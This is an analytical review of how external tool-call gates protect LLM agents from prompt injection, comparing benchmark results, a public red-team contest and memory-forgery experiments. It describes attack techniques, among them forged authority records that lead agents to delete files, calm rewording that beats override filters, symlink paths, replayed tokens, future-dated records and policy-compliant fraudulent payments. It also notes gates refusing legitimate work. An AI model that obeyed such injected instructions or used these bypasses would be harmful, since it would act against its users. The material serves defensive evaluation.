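Each row of the table compares results without and with a gate for the same model, tasks and attacks. In the FORGE row, the gate's policy checks where each argument came from.

| Gate and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without attacks |
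|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| FORGE, GPT-4o | 25.2% → 1.7% | 56.9% → 49.4% | −21.7 points |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 55.2% → 62.1% | −2.0 points |
| ToolFence, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 47.7% → 55.2% | −2.3 points |

These figures don't show which gate is best. The AgentCap and FORGE studies both tested GPT-4o on 949 attacks, but without a gate the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time in one study and 25.2% in the other, so the test conditions must have differed in some way that affected the results. ToolFence's figures are averages over six styles of attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each AgentCap condition once, while Palumbo and colleagues ran each FORGE condition five times.

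AgentDojo's score can also count an attack as successful when the agent attempted a tool call but the gate blocked it. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded attacks whose calls FORGE had blocked completely, the attack success rate fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

The policy had a large effect on task completion. Under a stricter policy, FORGE refused every consequential call once untrusted content had entered the agent's context. Attacks succeeded about as often as under the first policy (1.5%), but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 32% of its tasks, compared with 57% under the first policy.

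Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao traced AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o to three causes. Some attacks aimed only at the agent's written answer. In the others, the attacker exploited a gap in the policy, either by choosing an argument that the policy did not restrict or by supplying a value through a field that it had not marked as untrusted.

The main comparison in *PACE* by Li and colleagues uses the most successful group of attacks for each model instead of an average, so its figures don't belong in the table. On AgentDojo, the gate reduced this worst-case attack success rate from 100% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, from 99.8% to 5.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48.0% to zero for Qwen-3.8-27B. Task completion fell by at most 2.9 points, but on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases with a different mix, it fell from 76.8% to 67.2% for the Qwen model. All these figures come from a version of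 PACE that can restore a call blocked by one of its two checks if the other accepts it. PACE's full guarantee covers only a stricter version, which the researchers did not test.

EPIC28, the company behind Raucle, reports that its gate blocked every attacker-controlled call in 720 attempts on AgentDojo's banking suite. The benchmark still recorded some successful attacks, which EPIC28 attributes to a scoring flaw involving bank account numbers. The company says a small rate of successful attacks remained on other suites, mostly from attacks on the agent's written answers, but gives no number. Its account omits the model's name and the number of banking tasks the agent completed.

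A good result on AgentDojo may not carry over to harder attacks. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over several records, attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded 29.4% of the time with ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without it. An attacker can make a harmful action look like a necessary step by scattering instructions across logs, and ToolFence's reviewing model may then grant an overly broad permission.

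### Following business rules

Other tests measure whether agents follow an organization's rules when nobody is attacking them. Uchibeke cites an early result for PCAS (now called FORGE) in which compliance rose from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in the monitored runs. The remaining 7% presumably reflects something other than violations, such as unfinished tasks. The revised paper reports violations and completion separately.

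For that version, Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. A gate can raise success because an agent that is told why its call was denied can correct its mistake. In the 33 combinations of model and airline task where FORGE blocked at least one call, success rose by 31 percentage points. GPT-5.2's success on airline tasks rose by 14.5 points, while Gemini's fell by 1.5.

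Sankar and colleagues ran LeanGuard on the same benchmark with five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with it they executed none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained which rule each refused call had broken. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance.

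On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, its policy let agents read data but not change anything, so completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Some of the protection therefore came from refusing legitimate work too. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, completion stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

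LeanGuard was much less effective against attacks whose harm was in the text of a reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the gate and 41.0% without it.

### The Open Agent Passport contest

Uchibeke explains in *We built a public CTF to stress-test AI agent guardrails ($6,500 prizes)* that his own tests always passed because they covered only attacks he had imagined. His company, APort, therefore invited the public to attack its gate. According to CTFtime, a calendar of security contests, the event ran from 6 to 11 March 2026. Players tried to talk AI bank tellers into transferring simulated money. The contest had five levels, each with a different passport, and offered a $5,000 prize for beating the last level.

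| | Level 1, permissive policy | Level 5, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by players | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the gate | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls allowed | 581 | 0 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Seven of the level 1 wins came from a test period before APort had fully connected the gate. In another 202 attempts at that level, the model declined to propose a transfer. The gate allowed almost everything the model did propose, because the passport permitted any recipient and high amounts. The 74.6% therefore measures how often players persuaded the model to make a transfer that the policy allowed. At level 5, the model proposed more than two calls per attempt on average, and the gate denied them all.

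The meaning of the zero at level 5 depends on the policy, which Uchibeke's paper describes in two ways. In one passage, the passport grants no capabilities and has a $0 limit. In another, it permits transfers to listed recipients within set limits.

If the passport granted no capabilities, the gate had to deny every call, and a program that always returned "deny" would have scored the same. The score of zero would still be evidence that no transfers or malformed calls got past the gate (malformed calls made up 150 of the denials), but it would not show that the gate can tell a permitted transfer from a forbidden one.

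None of the 879 independent attempts succeeded, so the true success rate for similar attacks is probably below about 0.34%. If the passport listed permitted recipients and amounts, this result is also evidence that the gate compared calls with those terms correctly. But Uchibeke notes that the players had no access to the policy. They therefore could not deliberately look for a harmful transfer that met its terms.

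The recorded denial codes don't settle which description is right. Across the contest, 1,453 denials had the code for a missing capability, which fits the first description. But level 5 alone had 1,911 denials. Even if all 1,453 and the 150 denials for malformed calls occurred there, at least 308 had some other code. Uchibeke's printed algorithm would not produce another code for an active passport without capabilities, although the running software may order its checks differently.

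Under either description, the contest does not show how often the gate refuses proper transfers, because players were trying only to make improper ones. It also did not test every way around a gate, since Uchibeke, in *Can You Break an AI Guardrail*, asked players to look for gaps in how the gate evaluated policies, not for vulnerabilities in the code.

The contest's other levels show how much the gate's performance depends on the policy. APort reports that attackers won 2,027 rounds in total, so about 1,440 of those wins came at levels 2 to 4. The paper's totals imply that the gate made 1,940 decisions at those levels and allowed 1,437 of the calls.

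Uchibeke founded the company that built the gate, ran the contest and counted the results. He also acknowledges that players chose their own levels, so the groups at levels 1 and 5 may have differed. His later replay of human-written attacks is a better comparison because it used the same attacks with and without a gate.

### Letting the model decide which instruction to obey

Leong studied what happens when there is no gate and a model has to decide which of two conflicting instructions has authority. In the basic test, the agent's memory contains a record with an instruction to preserve files and a forged record with a claim to special authority and an instruction to delete them. The current version, from October 2026, corrects an earlier one whose headline results Leong says nobody should cite.

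The results depended heavily on wording. GPT-5.5 never deleted files in response to a notice full of phrases such as "override", but did so in 84% of trials when a calm request described the deletion as routine maintenance. The results also depended on the scoring rule. Across the same 14,294 trials of 29 models and model versions, the average deletion rate was 1.2% when only calls naming the protected folder or something inside it counted, 12.9% when calls on a parent folder also counted, and 20.2% when any deletion call counted.

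Leong then tested a monitor outside the model with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached a model. In a separate test, it rejected all 452 tokens presented again immediately after use. That test ran in a single process, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would stop two copies of a token that arrive at once or a replay after a restart.

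In 34 attempts, the path in the call went through a link to a location outside the permitted folder. A check on the path's text would have allowed all 34, but the monitor followed the links and denied the calls. In 42 trials, an attacker's text asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder and the agent held a valid token for it. The deletion ran in 31 of these trials, even though the monitor followed its policy correctly each time.

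### Who wrote the policies

In most of these tests, the gate's developers also wrote its policy, and they knew what the benchmark's tasks looked like. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the descriptions of the tools and user tasks, then froze them before the evaluation, which kept them from adjusting the rules to the results. But a company writing a policy can't know every task its agents will be given, so agents in real use would probably run into more false refusals.

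Policies that a model writes for each request avoid this advantage, but they can be too narrow. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a gate whose rules the agent's own model generates. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of the tasks without attacks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap. Progent's rules often permitted only the argument values that the model had predicted.

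ToolFence also has a model write its rules, and its monitor accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The monitor could not detect the fraud because the account number came from a trusted source.

### When the rules define the score

A score of zero violations is unsurprising when the gate's own policy decides which calls count as violations. LeanGuard scored zero on τ²-bench this way, since its Lean policy both blocks calls and defines the forbidden ones. The result confirms that the software works as designed, but it can't reveal a missing rule. Leong discloses a more extreme case. Only one of 473 attacks bypassed the monitor, but 440 never reached it, and the test automatically recorded those as "not bypassed". In the successful attack, one of the other 33, a record dated ten minutes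 in the future passed the check for old records because its computed age was negative.

A test is more informative when it defines violations separately from the gate's rules. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, counted violations with a hand-written checker that was independent of the gate's rules. By this measure, the gate reduced violations per action by factors of 26 and 4.5 in two customer-service domains. Nearly all the remaining violations were of rules that the system had failed to translate, so a score based on the gate's own rules would have missed them.

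A benchmark's definition of a successful attack can also be too narrow. When *NOMOS* ran with a second model on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the official attack success rate was zero, but the agent sent a payment to the wrong recipient in 11 of 140 cases. The user already knew these recipients, so the attacker didn't get the money and the benchmark counted the attack as a failure.

### What the attackers knew

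Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that several defences outside the model are reported to almost eliminate attacks on AgentDojo. But the AgentDojo tests of FORGE and ToolFence used fixed styles of attack. Some of these attacks exploited knowledge of the tools, but none changed in response to the gate's denials, whereas a real attacker's would.

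PACE includes a small test with adaptive attacks. For each of 30 attack goals, a search program had up to 50 tries and could change its text after each failure. It succeeded on 21 goals against the undefended agent and on none against PACE. With so few goals, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. The user's request authorized none of the 30 goals, so the search tested whether an attacker could get a forbidden call through.

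An attacker who has read the policy may be able to do harm using only calls it allows. If a bookkeeping grant allows payments of up to 500 euros to any supplier on a list, the attacker can aim for a payment of 499 euros to a listed supplier that is owed nothing. To measure this risk, testers would have to give attackers the policy and count every payment the company did not want, including those the policy allowed.
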